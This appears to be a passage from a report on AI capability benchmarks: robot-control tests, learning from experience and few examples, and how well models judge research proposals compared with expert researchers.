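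However, all nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing packages. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a toy piano, and scored 71.0 out of 100. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 46.1. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, nearly twice the 29.1 scored by Fable 5.1, which came out two months earlier.

Longer robot jobs are harder for AI models. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* describes Robots' Last Exam, which simulates whole jobs in places such as cafés and laboratories. Nine models controlling a realistic two-armed robot completed none of the 16 jobs. With free-floating grippers instead of a body, Fable 5.2 completed five, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. On separate short tasks that began from a prepared position, Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80. Controlling the body is therefore one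 difficulty, and another is that an early mistake can make later steps impossible.

Specialised robot models have different strengths from general models. GPT-6 Astra briefly led RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that its lead came mainly from tasks that need some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised models were more precise but could not handle changes in what the task meant.

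This is good evidence that general models lack something that specialists have, but they may lack robot data rather than a different kind of intelligence. Many specialised robot models are also neural networks, and some start from a general model trained on text and images. Slow control software also holds general models back. In an experiment with real robot arms, a company called Robocurve let Astra adjust its speed and send several commands at once. Astra's success rate at standing three bottles upright rose from five in ten attempts to ten in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

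### Learning on the job and from few examples

A person who starts a new job gets better at it for months. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can learn from past work only if somebody trains it again or a scaffold saves information from that work for it to read later.

Learning within a single task is easier to test. *CL-BENCH* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context learning and tests whether models can use new knowledge from the material they are given. ARC-AGI-3 also tests it, and scores there depend heavily on what the scaffold preserves. But an agent that learns a game in one session may have to relearn it in the next.

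Saved notes are a partial solution. In Artificial Analysis's robot test, each model had five practice runs per task and could write instructions for its later attempts. Notes work well for facts and procedures that can be put into words, but less well for a skill such as judging how hard to grip a glass. Training a model's parameters on new experience can damage older abilities, as Houliston and colleagues found when they made models memorise facts. A convincing test would be to give an agent the same job for several months, then compare it with a fresh copy given only the first agent's notes. If the two did equally well, note-taking would be a good substitute for lasting learning in that job.

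Models can now learn some tasks from few examples, an ability once said to need a different kind of intelligence. Leading models can infer the rule of an ARC puzzle from a few grids, and Astra needed less experience of the games than most people did. Yet these models first learned from trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps 100 million by the age of 13. The comparison is not quite fair, since children also learn by seeing, touching and talking to people, and are born with brains shaped by evolution. Still, it suggests that models need very long training on a vast number of examples before they can learn quickly from a few.

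### Judging research proposals

Training models to choose which research to do is hard, because nobody knows whether a choice was right until much later, if ever. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose between pairs of AI safety proposals as experienced researchers would.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers at a time scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only the judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about. Those two steps raised the estimated agreement between researchers from 53% to 68%. Further filters, including one that kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of them.

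With so few pairs, luck plays a large part. A model that guesses will score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 5.2 \text{ percentage points.}$$

A model that guesses at random will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, and Fable 5 was at the edge of that range. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after Fable 5, scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general agentic tests. Unlike the robot scores, these scores did not clearly rise with newer models.

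The weakness may depend on whether the two proposals answer the same research question. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When proposals answer the same question, models seem to give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. The time spent on each proposal may also matter. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model used very few tokens and could not search the web. Agreement with researchers is also only a proxy for being right, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

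Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *SoundnessBench*, from 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a leading conference. They labelled the proposals using reviewers' scores for soundness. The test's size reduces the role of luck, but it still measures agreement with experts, and an idea can be sound without being worth pursuing.

Models do much better at reviewing finished work. In a study by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard, three former journal editors compared human reviews of academic papers with reviews by Claude Opus and preferred the AI reviews 87% of the time, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'*. The editors judged only ten pairs, but the human reviewers had been paid to do a careful job. A reviewer can check a finished paper's methods and results for mistakes, whereas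 someone choosing between proposals has to predict results that do not exist yet.
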